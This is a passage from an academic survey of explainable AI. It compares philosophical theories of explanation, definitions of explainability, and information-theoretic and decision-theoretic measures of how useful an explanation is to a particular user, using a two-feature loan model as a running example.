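Kitcher and Salmon pressed this point against van Fraassen in 1987. They objected that he puts no limits on the relevance relation, and that without limits anything can explain anything. The loan model is enough to see the problem. Suppose that the lender's office has a blue door, and let A be the statement "the door is blue, and either the door isn't blue or the model refuses this applicant". A is true. Now choose a relevance relation that holds between A and her refusal, and between nothing else. "Because A" is then a direct answer to the question of why the model refused her, and it does very well on van Fraassen's own tests:

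1. Everyone involved knows that the door is blue and that the model refused her, so their background knowledge makes A certain.
2. A implies that the model refuses her, so it favours refusal over approval as strongly as any answer could.
3. No other statement bears the chosen relation to her refusal, so A has no rivals.

Van Fraassen could protest that nobody has ever wanted that sort of reason, but people do sincerely want bad sorts of reason. Kitcher and Salmon's own example is an astrologer who asks about the date of President Kennedy's death. They conclude that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. If he rules out relations such as astral influence, he has to grant that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he doesn't want to do as an empiricist.

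People who explain models give up less by accepting the restriction. They can say that a reason counts only if the prediction depended on it. Harding and colleagues make this part of what "because" means, so that a claim using the word is true only if what follows it is an *actual cause*, an event that contributed to the one being explained. The simplest test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. A lender can run that test by changing something and running the model again, and repainting the door would not change the prediction.

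The restriction also makes answers more informative. Suppose Bob knows that Alice would have a tan if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she had gone to a tanning salon. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon fit the tan he sees. If Alice says only that she was in Rome, three remain, and in one of them it was raining and the tan came from the salon. If she says that she is tanned *because* she was in Rome, Bob can rule out that one too. It was sunny in both of the remaining combinations, so he also learns what the weather was.

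For the applicant with two problems, the simple test identifies neither as a cause, because either alone is enough for a refusal. Most theories of actual causation avoid this by considering what would have happened under some other condition, for instance if her income had been steady. Harding and colleagues assume a theory of this kind, under which both problems count as causes. Dependence is therefore enough to rule out the door, but a lender with room for one sentence in the letter still doesn't know which cause to give.

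### One history, many answers

Peter Railton (1981) and David Lewis (1986) both hold that an event's causal history is the same whoever asks, but that the asker's interests and knowledge decide which part of it will serve as an explanation. Railton imagines an *ideal explanatory text* for each event, which would set out everything that brought the event about and the laws involved. Nobody could write such a text, but an actual answer explains to the extent that it gives information about it. For Lewis, to explain an event is to provide information about its causal history. On both accounts, Hanson's physician and planner are describing different parts of the same history.

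This is the most useful philosophical position for the question about models because it separates two easily confused judgements. Whether the arrears helped cause the refusal depends on the model and the file, while whether an explanation should mention them depends on what the applicant already knows and wants to do. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* makes nearly the same distinction when it holds that explainability differs from explaining on every pragmatic theory.

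Choosing the right extract may not be enough, though. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, recall a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman was asked why magnets repel each other. He replied that it depended on what the interviewer already knew, and that any answer could lead to more questions. Someone who lacks the concepts the ideal text uses won't understand much of any extract from it. She needs a translation, or some lessons first, and which one she needs can't be determined from the text alone. This hardly matters for a loan rule with two conditions. But the complete history of a large network's prediction would include every step of its calculation, and nearly everyone would need a translation.

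### Definitions with blanks

The same positions appear among people who define explainability for software. Most of their definitions make "explainable" relative to who asks, much as "poisonous" is relative to the animal and the dose. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but, in ordinary amounts, harmless to people, so "chocolate is poisonous" is neither true nor false until we name the animal and the dose. Once we do, a vet can settle the question, so the answer isn't a matter of opinion.

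Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, because the audience determines both which details to give and whether the result is clear. They also write that users' goals matter, but their definition does not mention goals. Under it, an applicant who is merely curious and one who means to reapply count as the same audience, unless the description of the audience includes their goals.

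*Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) reviewed 229 papers and then discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. It defines a system as explainable with respect to an *aspect*, relative to an *addressee*, in a *context*, if and only if some explainer can enable the addressee to understand that aspect by giving information. The aspect might be the system's decision, its inner logic, its accuracy or the information it has about the user. The context includes factors such as time pressure and what is at stake.

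If the aspect is the lender's decision and the addressee is the applicant, the model may not be explainable to her when the context is a letter full of jargon that she reads alone. The same model may be explainable to her if the context is half an hour with a patient clerk. The definition is also quite broad, because it requires only that *some* explainer exists. A very opaque system would count as explainable if one gifted engineer could make it clear to her, unless the context excludes the engineer. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) deals with this by also specifying the means of producing the explanation, which could be the system itself, another system or a human expert. An explanation that is possible in theory doesn't count if no such means can produce it.

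*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several definitions that differ on how well an explanation must work. One, from Köhl and colleagues, requires an explanation to make *any* representative of the target group understand. Read strictly, this means that one confused applicant is enough to disqualify an explanation. Leue and colleagues prefer to say that an explanation *contributes* to a representative's understanding, in a context and with a goal. This is perhaps too easy to satisfy, since a letter that helps a little would qualify. They also distinguish the system that gives the explanation from the system being explained. In their example, a smart coffee machine fails and an app later tells the owner about it. They also propose adding correctness to the definition, which seems necessary because a false account can leave someone feeling that she understands.

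Sokol and Flach treat explainability as a process in which someone reasons about transparent insights into a model, using background knowledge, and reaches understanding. Even to learn something from a shallow decision tree, a reader needs to know how to follow its branches and what its features mean. An algorithm can do the reasoning for the reader, for example by searching a large tree and reporting a similar case that got a different prediction. Sokol and Flach suggest testing understanding by questioning the person afterwards, as a teacher would, but warn that someone can memorise answers without being able to apply them to a new problem.

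A more formal definition comes from software engineering. In the framework that *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) adopts, an addressee A has a model of the system, M_A, and some beliefs about the situation, B_A. When A sees something, T, that these don't account for, an explanation is whatever X fills the gap:

M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T.

Suppose a clerk knows the lending rule and knows that an applicant has a steady income, but is puzzled that he was refused a loan. The explanation is that he has arrears, which, together with what the clerk already knows, guarantees the refusal. A colleague who already knew about the arrears would have nothing left to explain. This is essentially Hempel's view of explanation as an argument, with the premises divided between those the addressee already has and those the explainer must supply.

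Adding a fact to the addressee's beliefs is not enough when one of those beliefs is wrong. If the clerk believes that a steady income guarantees approval, she has to drop that belief. Hempel gives a similar example. A friend reports that his teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch, which seems impossible to anyone who thinks that no metal melts at that temperature. The helpful reply is that some alloys do, and that practical jokers have spoons made of one. We would have no reason to tell this to somebody who didn't share the mistake.

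Atakishiyev and colleagues take a mixed position. They call interpretability a static property that every model could be scored on, but hold that explanations should fit the recipient's background knowledge. Yet they define an explainable model as one that can provide explanations without extra computation, a definition that doesn't mention the recipient. On their scale of explanatory systems from level 0 to level 4, knowledge of the recipient comes in only at level 3.

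| Definition | What we must specify | What makes "explainable" (or "explanation") apply |
|---|---|---|
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | the model | the model can provide explanations without extra computation |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | the model and the audience | its details or reasons make its functioning clear or easy to understand |
| *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* | the system, the thing explained, the target group and the means | the means can produce an explanation for that group |
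| Chazette and colleagues | the system, the aspect, the addressee and the context | some explainer can enable the addressee to understand the aspect |
| Leue and colleagues | the thing explained, a representative of a target group, the context and the goal | the information contributes to the representative's understanding |
| Sokol and Flach | the insights into the model, the recipient's background knowledge and the context | reasoning about the insights leads to understanding |
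| *Behavior-Driven Explainability* | the addressee's model and beliefs, and the thing explained | adding the explanation makes the thing follow |

### Whether understanding comes first

Philosophers who write about AI have continued the older argument. Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), thinks the field should first work out what it means for someone to understand a model, then look for explanations that produce that understanding. This lets him relax the requirement that an explanation be strictly true, which he thinks is impossible to meet for many machine-learning models. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson, in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), make explainability relative to an audience and its purposes. On their view, explainability depends on whether an explainer can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences those purposes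 require.

Juan Durán, in *Dissecting Scientific Explanation in AI* (2021), starts with the structure of a scientific explanation rather than its audience. An explanation needs something that explains, something explained, and an explanatory relation between them. He then adds the people who receive the explanation and their circumstances as a further component.

The difference matters most for simplified copies of a model, such as a short rule that matches a network's predictions nine times in ten. Páez can accept the copy as a route to understanding the network. Someone who follows Durán will first ask what relates the copy to the prediction it is supposed to explain, and saying that the two usually agree is a weak answer. Rudin gives the example of a copy that uses race to mimic a model that doesn't use it. A defendant who accepted that copy would understand the copy rather than the model,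 which suggests that Durán's question should come first. But Durán's test wouldn't show whether the copy was useful to her, so a copy could pass it and still be useless to her.

A vendor who says only that a product is explainable leaves the buyer to guess what about it can be explained, and to whom. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* predicts that particular fields will eventually agree on what needs to be explainable to whom, so that people in a field can just say "explainable" and be understood. "Poisonous" already works this way on plant labels in garden centres, where everybody takes it to mean poisonous to people, and a dog owner has to ask whether the plant is also poisonous to dogs.

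## Measuring an explanation by what it adds to a user's knowledge

A definition of explainability can include the user without providing a way to measure how well an explanation serves them. Jung and Nardelli measure this in bits, by how much the explanation reduces the user's uncertainty about the prediction. They also use the measure to choose explanations, so a lender could in principle apply their method to get a different explanation for each clerk.

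### From a user signal to an explanation

The method works for any model, because it needs only the model's predictions and not its inner workings. It goes as follows:

1. Collect a sample of cases, with the model's prediction ŷ for each.
2. Ask the user for a signal u on every case, such as her own rough guess.
3. Fix the set of allowed explanations, for example "give the values of at most *s* features".
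4. From that set, choose the explanation e with the largest I(e; ŷ | u).

Without the limit in step 3, giving any user the complete file would get the top score. Jung and Nardelli describe the choice of allowed explanations as a trade-off between how comprehensible they are, how informative they are and how much computing they take.

Step 4 turns into a familiar statistical problem if the features follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution and both the prediction and the user signal are weighted sums of features. In that case uncertainty depends only on variance:

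I(e; ŷ | u) = ½ log₂ (σ²(ŷ | u) / σ²(ŷ | u, e)).

The numerator is the variance that remains in the prediction for someone who knows the user signal, and no explanation can change it. The best explanation is therefore the one that makes the denominator smallest. The denominator is the smallest average squared error that anyone can achieve with an approximation of the form

ŷ ≈ αu + Σ βᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the features that the explanation mentions. The task is thus to regress the prediction on the user signal and a few features, and then to tell the user about the features that the regression keeps. Statisticians call this sparse regression. Trying every possible set of features takes too long when there are many, but if the features are only weakly correlated with one another and with u, a standard shortcut, the Lasso, usually finds the same set.

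Suppose a scoring model computes ŷ = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ from three independent features, each with variance 1. The variance of the score is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. If we ignore what the user knows, the best single feature to mention is z₁, which reduces the variance to 5 and so gives ½ log₂ (14/5) ≈ 0.74 bits of information about the score. For a user who already knows z₁, the variance is already 5. Mentioning z₁ gives her no information, while mentioning z₂ reduces the variance to 1 and gives about 1.16 bits.

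Because the regression chooses the weight α, the formula ignores whether the user's guesses are right. A clerk who always expected the opposite of what the model did would have nothing to learn under this formula, because anyone who knew she was always wrong could reverse her guesses. But the clerk doesn't know this, so she needs an explanation more than most users do. The formula measures what someone could infer from the user signal if they knew exactly how it relates to the predictions.

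Jung and Nardelli report very little evidence that the method works. They test it on an aerial photograph of Helsinki, in which a model predicts the grey level of one pixel from those nearby. The user signal is the average of the nearby pixels, which is what someone with experience of image processing might guess. The paper describes this set-up and refers readers to an online notebook for the results. No person supplied a signal or received an explanation. Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, a master's thesis that builds on the method, also points out that the regression picks the same features for every case, so it explains the model in general and not the individual prediction. Karner's own version chooses features case by case, but its experiments use simulated users.

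### The loan model, user by user

The loan model is small enough to work out the measure for every kind of user. Without a user in the formula, income and arrears tie. Learning either one reduces the uncertainty about the prediction from 0.811 to 0.5 bits, a gain of 0.311. The tie disappears for a user who already knows one of them:

| What the user already knows | Told about income (x₁) | Told about arrears (x₂) | Told about both |
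|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 |
| income | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| arrears | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the two single-fact explanations is reversed between the two clerks (second and third rows). But in every row, telling the user both facts (last column) gives her at least as many bits as telling her one. The clerks need different explanations only because the lender has room for one fact. That limit hardly matters with two features, but a lender whose model used two hundred could not send them all.

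The clerk who has read the payslips also learns more from the arrears explanation than a stranger would, because the fact about arrears is most informative when combined with what the payslips show. Prior knowledge can therefore increase what a person gains from an explanation.

These figures are averages, and a true explanation can make a particular prediction harder to foresee. For example, suppose the model refuses an applicant who has a steady income and arrears. A stranger who learns only that the income is steady lowers their estimate of the probability of refusal from ¾ to ½, which makes the refusal about 0.585 bits more surprising. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the same effect for a related measure, where a negative score on a single case means that a predictor would have done better without the information it was given.

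### A user without limits

The zeros in the last row of the table don't depend on the loan model being simple. A model's prediction follows from the features, so a user who has the features and the model, and who can do any calculation, is never uncertain about the prediction. An explanation can't remove more uncertainty than there is:

0 ≤ I(e; ŷ | u) ≤ H(ŷ | u) = 0.

This is as true of a network with billions of weights as of a rule with two conditions. Every explanation of every model would add 0 bits to such a user's knowledge. People therefore need explanations because of their own limits, and it matters which limits they have.

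Unlike the clerk with the payslips, who lacks part of the file, another clerk might have the whole file but not know the rule. Suppose he thinks the model is equally likely to require both a steady income and no arrears, or only no arrears. The two rules give different results for the quarter of applicants who have an unsteady income and no arrears. He has one bit of uncertainty about each of these applicants and none about the rest, so his average uncertainty is 0.25 bits. Telling him the rule would remove this uncertainty, but no further fact about an applicant would reduce it. Jung and Nardelli's formula would put his uncertainty at zero, because it treats the model as fixed and assumes that the user knows how predictions vary with the signal. To represent this clerk, we would have to treat the rule as an unknown.

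A third user might have the file and a printout of the model but be unable to do the arithmetic. Jung and Nardelli use Shannon's measures of information, which count everything that follows from what a person has, whether or not she could work it out. They can partly avoid this problem by letting u be her rough guess instead of the file. But once she receives the explanation, the formula again treats her as knowing everything that anyone could infer from u and e together.

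### What a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the perfect reasoner with one that has limited computing power. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans by Shannon's measure, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to everybody else.

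The limit takes the form of a set V, which contains the prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule f in V takes what the reader has seen, X, and returns a probability for each possible value of Y, the thing she wants to predict. Her remaining uncertainty is whatever the best rule in V leaves:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y).

The *usable information* in X is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

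I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the reader has seen nothing. Xu and colleagues require V to include rules that ignore X, so on average the reader can't be worse off for having seen it. If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as Shannon's.

A hypothetical clerk has a loan applicant's whole file but can consult only one entry when predicting what the model will do. Whether he looks at income or arrears, 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, so the file gives him 0.311 usable bits, while a reader without that limit would get 0.811. The lender then adds an entry for how many of the two conditions the applicant meets. The clerk can now consult that entry alone and predict approval if the count is two, which leaves no uncertainty, so the new entry gives him 0.5 usable bits. Under Jung and Nardelli's formula it gives 0, because the count follows from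 the rest of the file.

Xu and colleagues say that computation can "create usable information" in this way. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing adds no information and only makes existing information more usable. This describes many explanations of large models. Everything in them was already in the weights and the input, but not in a form that anyone could use. Information inside a network can also be hard to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that if a network's internal values encode a fact in a highly nonlinear way, they can contain a lot of information about it even though a simple predictor can extract very little.

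*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what an observer with limited computing power can learn and what will always look random to it. The learnable part is called *epiplexity*. One example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules repeatedly update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell. A limited one does better to learn about the moving shapes that emerge and how they interact, even though the rules don't mention any shapes. People may understand a large network in a similar way, by learning patterns that its designers never wrote down. But Finzi and colleagues developed their measure for choosing training data, and their observers are neural networks, not people.

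V is much harder to specify when the reader is a person. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from a sample if V isn't too complex, but V has to be specified first, and nobody has a list of the prediction rules that a particular clerk can follow. In practice, researchers use a type of computer program in place of the reader. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025), for example, uses a restricted family of classifiers to represent non-ideal observers of images. The resulting number measures how useful the information is to those classifiers. Only an experiment can show whether the information is equally useful to a human observer.

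### What the user considers possible

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation relative to a user's knowledge without measuring anything in bits. They represent what she knows by the set K of situations that she considers possible. A statement A, such as "the applicant has arrears", explains a fact relative to K if it meets four conditions:

1. The fact holds in every situation in K, which means that the user already accepts it.
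2. In every situation in K where A is true, A is enough to cause the fact.
3. No part of A would meet condition 2 without the rest.
4. A is true in some of the situations in K and false in others, so it is possible but not something she already knows.

Their main example is a forest fire for which two arsonists have dropped matches. If one match was enough, either arsonist alone explains the fire. If it took both, naming one arsonist is only a partial explanation, because the other still has to be found. A refusal by the loan model is like the first case, because either problem is enough for a refusal. An approval is like the second, because it requires both problems to be absent.

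A stranger who knows the lending rule and knows that the model refused an applicant is left with three possible combinations of income and arrears. "She has arrears" and "her income is unsteady" each meet all four conditions of the definition. "She did not meet the conditions for approval" fails the fourth because it is true in all three combinations, so the definition excludes placebic explanations like this one.

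For the clerk with the payslips, this definition and the measure in bits give opposite results. If the payslips show a steady income, telling her about the arrears before she hears the decision gives her one bit of information about it. Once she hears that the model refused the applicant, she can infer the arrears, so under Halpern and Pearl's definition nothing remains to explain. If the payslips show an unsteady income, she can already predict the refusal, so learning about the arrears gives her 0 bits. Yet Halpern and Pearl would count the arrears as an explanation, because she doesn't know whether there are any, and if there are, they are also a cause of the refusal.

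The results differ because Halpern and Pearl's user already knows the outcome, whereas Jung and Nardelli's is still trying to predict it. A loan applicant who has been refused is like Halpern and Pearl's user. If she knows that her income is unsteady but has forgotten an old unpaid bill, she needs to hear about the bill, yet the measure in bits gives it no value.

Halpern and Pearl can also represent the clerk who doesn't know the rule. They borrow an example from Gärdenfors about Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked with asbestos, but not that asbestos causes cancer, needs to be told about the link, while someone who knows about the link but not about his job needs to be told about the job. Halpern and Pearl therefore let K contain different causal models as well as different facts. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that this doesn't require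 extending the definition, since one can add a variable to the situation whose value determines which model is right.

Unlike the measure in bits, the basic definition can't rank explanations. Halpern and Pearl add probabilities to do this, but they concede that they have no way to weigh how likely an explanation is to be true against how much it explains. For example, oxygen is almost certain to have been present at a forest fire, but its presence explains almost nothing about why the fire happened.

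### When the system is wrong about the user

Any of these methods can fail if the system's model of what the user knows is wrong. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, study this with a story about three housemates. Mary wants to explain why the floor is wet. Bob knows that the roof has a hole in it but slept through the rain, so she tells him that it rained. Tom saw the rain but has been away and hasn't heard about the hole, so she tells him about the hole. Like the two clerks, Bob and Tom each lack the fact that the other has.

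Shvo and colleagues say that a statement explains a fact to a listener if, after revising his beliefs to accept the statement, he believes the fact and his beliefs are consistent. They call Mary's beliefs about a listener *adequate*, with respect to a fact, if the statements she thinks would explain it to him are exactly those that would. Her beliefs about Bob can be inadequate in several ways. If she forgets that he knows about the hole, she will tell him about both the hole and the rain, which is more than he needs. If she confuses him with Tom, she will mention only the hole, and he still won't see why the floor is wet. If she thinks he already knows the floor is wet, she will say nothing.

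We can measure these mistakes in the loan example. The clerk has read the payslips, and the lender's system can send her one fact. The fact from the credit file would give her 0.5 bits. If the system models her as the colleague who has the credit file, it sends the fact about the applicant's income and calculates a gain of 0.5 bits, but she gains none. If it models her as having read nothing, the two facts tie, and choosing between them at random gives her 0.25 bits on average. If it models her as having read everything, it sends nothing, and she gains nothing.

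Personalising explanations can therefore be worse than giving everyone the same one. Suppose that nine clerks in ten read payslips and the rest read credit files. Showing all of them the arrears delivers 0.45 bits on average. A system that first identifies which group each clerk belongs to delivers 0.5 bits when it is right and nothing when it is wrong, so it has to be right more than 90% of the time to do better. If the two groups were the same size, it would only have to be right more than half the time.

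The simplest remedy, which Shvo and colleagues suggest, is to ask the clerk what she has read. They also cite methods for learning a rough model of the listener and for finding explanations that work for several possible listeners. Their adequacy condition is stricter than a lender would need, because it requires the system to be right about every statement it could make, not just the one sentence the lender sends.

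### Foreseeing a refusal and knowing the reason for it

Even with perfect information about the user, a system could maximise the bits by announcing the prediction. "The model will refuse this applicant" removes all of any user's uncertainty about whether the model will refuse, so no explanation can score higher. Under Shvo and colleagues' definition, too, "the floor is wet" explains to Bob that the floor is wet, as long as he believes what he is told. Jung and Nardelli's formula doesn't rule out such announcements, so somebody has to decide to exclude them from the set of allowed explanations.

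*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) is designed to measure only what a written explanation adds to the question and its answer. It compares each explanation with a *vacuous* one that merely joins the question to the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" for a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh. Chen and colleagues train one language model to predict the answer from the vacuous sentence alone, and another to predict it from that sentence plus the real explanation. The score is the usable information about the answer gained by adding the explanation. On a set of commonsense questions, two older metrics based on accuracy gave the vacuous sentences quite high scores, while REV, by design, gave them low ones.

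One problem with this comparison is that the vacuous sentence already contains the answer. A perfect reader could pick it out, and every explanation would then score zero. A positive score therefore seems to depend on the language model failing to use the sentence fully. *RORA* (2024) found that an explanation got a high score (0.436) even when it only repeated the question. RORA uses the question as the baseline instead, because people have normally read the question before they judge an explanation of the answer.

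Bits also fail to distinguish causes from signs. Halpern and Pearl make this objection to measures based only on probability, using the example of a falling barometer, which is a good sign of rain but doesn't cause it. If the lender had sent a reminder to every applicant with arrears and to nobody else, telling the payslip clerk that an applicant received one would give her 0.5 bits, as much as telling her about the arrears. But if the model doesn't use reminders, it would have refused the applicant with or without one. In the Gaussian case, the regression may even select a feature that the model ignores, if that feature tracks several of the features the model uses better than any one of them does.

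Karner identifies another failure, *output encoding*, in methods that choose which features to show for each case. For example, a model multiplies two features that each equal 1 or −1. The explainer shows the first feature when the product is 1 and the second when it is −1. The displayed value alone gives no information about the product, since the hidden feature could be either number. But a user who knows the pattern can tell the prediction from *which* feature appears, so the explanation scores a full bit of information. Karner proposes counting only the information in the displayed values. This works in theory, but two attempts to train a practical explainer this way failed. One did not significantly reduce output encoding, and the other made training unstable and the explanations less informative.

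Requiring that a reason be a cause would deal with the reminder, but not with the applicant who already knows that the model refused her. For her, we have to count bits about the predictions she would get if her file were different, rather than about the prediction she received. Suppose she knows that she has arrears and an unsteady income, and thinks it equally likely that the model requires both a steady income and no arrears, or only no arrears. She would be refused under either rule, so learning which one the model uses adds nothing to her knowledge of whether it refused her. But if she paid off her arrears, she would be approved only under the second rule, so the same explanation gives her one bit about what would happen then.

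This is much closer to what people mean by knowing why. Someone who could say what the loan model would do with each of the four combinations of income and arrears would know the whole rule. A large network has too many possible changes for anyone to learn the result of each, so a measure of this kind would have to weight some changes more than others. For the applicant, it makes sense to start with the changes she could make.

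## Judging an explanation by the decision it serves

An applicant who wants to know which changes would get her approved has to choose what to do, and an explanation can lead her to a good or bad choice. Decision theorists describe such a choice as a *decision problem*, which lists the available actions and gives a payoff for each action in each possible state of the world. Ranking explanations by payoff can give a different order from ranking them by bits of information, because a person can learn something that gives her no reason to act differently.

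For example, a stranger has to guess what the loan model will decide and wins one point for a correct guess. Knowing nothing about the applicant, she guesses "refuse" and is right three times in four. Telling her whether the applicant has arrears gives her 0.311 bits of information about the decision, but her average score stays at ¾. If there are arrears, she guesses "refuse", as before. If there are none, approval and refusal are equally likely, so she is right half the time whatever she guesses.

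### A burnt house

Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the payoff a user can expect after hearing it, minus the payoff he could expect without it:

Goodness(e) = Σₐ π(a | e) R(a, w) − Σₐ π(a) R(a, w).

Here R(a, w) is the payoff of action a in the true situation w, π(a) is the probability that the user chooses a without an explanation, and π(a | e) is the probability that he chooses it after hearing e. The user chooses according to his beliefs, but the score depends on the true situation. A "because" statement must also name an actual cause. Harding and colleagues use this requirement to avoid the relevance objection to van Fraassen.

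In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour, Bob, asks Alice why. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but he doesn't know whether such fires depend on thatch alone, drought alone, both together or either one. He thinks the four possibilities are equally likely. Alice knows that the fire needed both. Bob is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. Replacing it scores 0 in every case, while keeping it scores +1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does.

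Harding and colleagues allow for users who don't always choose the best action. Bob picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the payoff he expects from it). The number β, the *rationality parameter*, is 0 for someone who chooses at random and infinite for someone who always picks the action that looks best. With β = 1, the results are:

| What Alice cites | Payoff Bob expects from keeping his roof | Probability that he keeps it | His average payoff in fact | Change |
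|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.38 | |
| the thatch | −1.00 | 0.27 | −0.27 | +0.11 |
| the drought | −0.33 | 0.42 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| both | −1.00 | 0.27 | −0.27 | +0.11 |

The thatch and the drought were both causes, and citing either one rules out one of four equally likely possibilities, so either message gives Bob about 0.42 bits of information. Yet hearing about the drought makes him slightly worse off, because it raises the probability that only drought matters from ¼ to ⅓, and that is the only case where he should keep his roof. Citing both causes is no better for him than citing the thatch alone, since he only needs to know whether thatch is a cause.

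Another user is thinking of moving to an area without droughts. Moving scores 0, and staying scores +1 if drought plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. For him the two figures swap, so hearing about the drought is worth +0.11 and hearing about the thatch −0.04. If Alice thinks the person asking is equally likely to face either choice, the two messages are equally valuable. If the person already knows that drought was a cause, only the thatch is worth mentioning, so Harding and colleagues don't need a separate rule that explanations should tell the user something new. The user's aims don't have to be respectable either, since an owner who hopes his house will burn down so that he can claim the insurance also gains 0.11 from hearing about the thatch.

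These gains and losses arise because Bob chooses somewhat erratically. With an infinite β he would replace the roof without any explanation, since keeping the thatch has an expected payoff of −0.5, and neither message would change his mind. A perfect maximiser gains from an explanation only if it changes what he does. Suppose that keeping the thatch scored +4 instead of +1 when only drought matters. If nobody explained the fire, he would keep the thatch because he would expect a payoff of +0.25, and he would lose a point. Hearing about the thatch would make him replace it and gain him 1 point, but hearing about the drought would not change his choice.

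The calculation also simplifies Harding and colleagues' definition. It treats Bob as a *literal listener*, who accepts a message and rules out whatever contradicts it. Their full definition uses a *pragmatic listener*, who also considers why the speaker chose that message and not another. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason but wonders whether Charlie is also cross that Bob forgot his birthday. Alice has time only to say "because you were late". If Bob takes this literally, he learns nothing new. But he was going to apologise for being late anyway, so Alice would have mentioned the birthday instead if it had mattered. He infers that it didn't and doesn't bring it up.

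The same kind of inference could hurt the applicant with arrears and an irregular income. Suppose the lender's letter mentions only her arrears. If she reads it literally, she will keep in mind that her income might count against her too. If she trusts the lender to mention everything important, she may conclude that her income is fine, pay off the debt and be refused again. Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows the whole situation and wants only to help, though they note that one could drop both assumptions. The second assumption seems doubtful for lenders, who may word their letters to avoid complaints.

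### What an explanation could do and what it does

Alice could choose the best message because she knew Bob's payoffs, his beliefs and the truth. Somebody who tests explanations for a hospital or a bank has to estimate such things from data. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose three quantities to estimate:

- **Theoretical value:** how much better could an ideal decision-maker do with the features of each case than with only the overall frequencies? The researcher takes past cases with known outcomes, estimates how features and outcomes go together, and calculates the best average payoff with and without the features.
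- **Human-complementary value:** how much of the useful information do people's own decisions fail to reflect? The researcher collects their decisions without the explanation, works out how well an ideal decision-maker could do from those decisions alone, and subtracts this from the best payoff with the features.
- **Behavioural value:** how much do people in fact improve? The researcher gives the explanation to some participants at random and compares the average payoffs.

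In symbols,

theoretical value = R(X) − R(∅),

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(A),

behavioural value = B(with) − B(without).

R is the best average payoff anyone could get from the information in brackets. X stands for the features, ∅ for no information about the individual case, and A for people's own decisions. B is the average payoff people actually get.

Only the behavioural value is defined in terms of the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction can't raise the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who already has both, just as it can't give her any new information. To compare explanations, they also calculate how much of the theoretical and human-complementary value each one provides by itself, and how much users would still have to get from the features.

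In the guessing game with the loan model, the theoretical value is ¼, because a perfect guesser scores 1 with both features and ¾ with neither. The explanation about arrears provides none of this value by itself, since it won the stranger no extra points. But suppose the clerk with the payslips guesses "approve" whenever the income is steady. Someone who saw only her guesses could be right ¾ of the time, and someone who also saw the arrears could always be right. The explanation would therefore supply the full ¼ to a person who already knew the income. If an experiment found that her score rose from 75% to 90%, the behavioural value would be 0.15, three-fifths of the ¼ available.

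The estimates are harder to make for images and texts, because almost every case is unique and a naive calculation would let the ideal decision-maker memorise the outcomes and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check the result on held-back cases. People may also know things that aren't in the model's features. If adding people's decisions to the features raises the best achievable payoff, the benchmark has to include those decisions.

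Their medical example uses hospital records and chest X-rays to decide whether a patient with possible heart dysfunction should have a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores 0.5. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from making the same decision for every patient. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the baseline decisions reflected almost none of the useful information. Showing similar past patients provided more value by itself than LIME or SHAP, two popular tools that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Every explanation provided far less value than the features themselves. However, Guo and colleagues generated the baseline decisions by applying a fixed rule to written radiology reports, rather than collecting them from doctors.

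They also reanalysed two experiments with real participants, and they ran an audit in which the task was to tell whether a language model's training data had included toxic comments. The behavioural values, in percentage points of accuracy, were as follows:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spot deceptive hotel reviews | highlighted words | +10 (7 to 13) |
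| | similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | randomly highlighted words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Judge whether book reviews are positive | four kinds | between 0 and +1 |
| Judge whether beer reviews are positive | four kinds | between −2 and 0 |
| Audit a language model | descriptions of one or two internal features | 0 |
| | descriptions of three | +2 (1 to 3) |
| | descriptions of five | +4 (3 to 5) |

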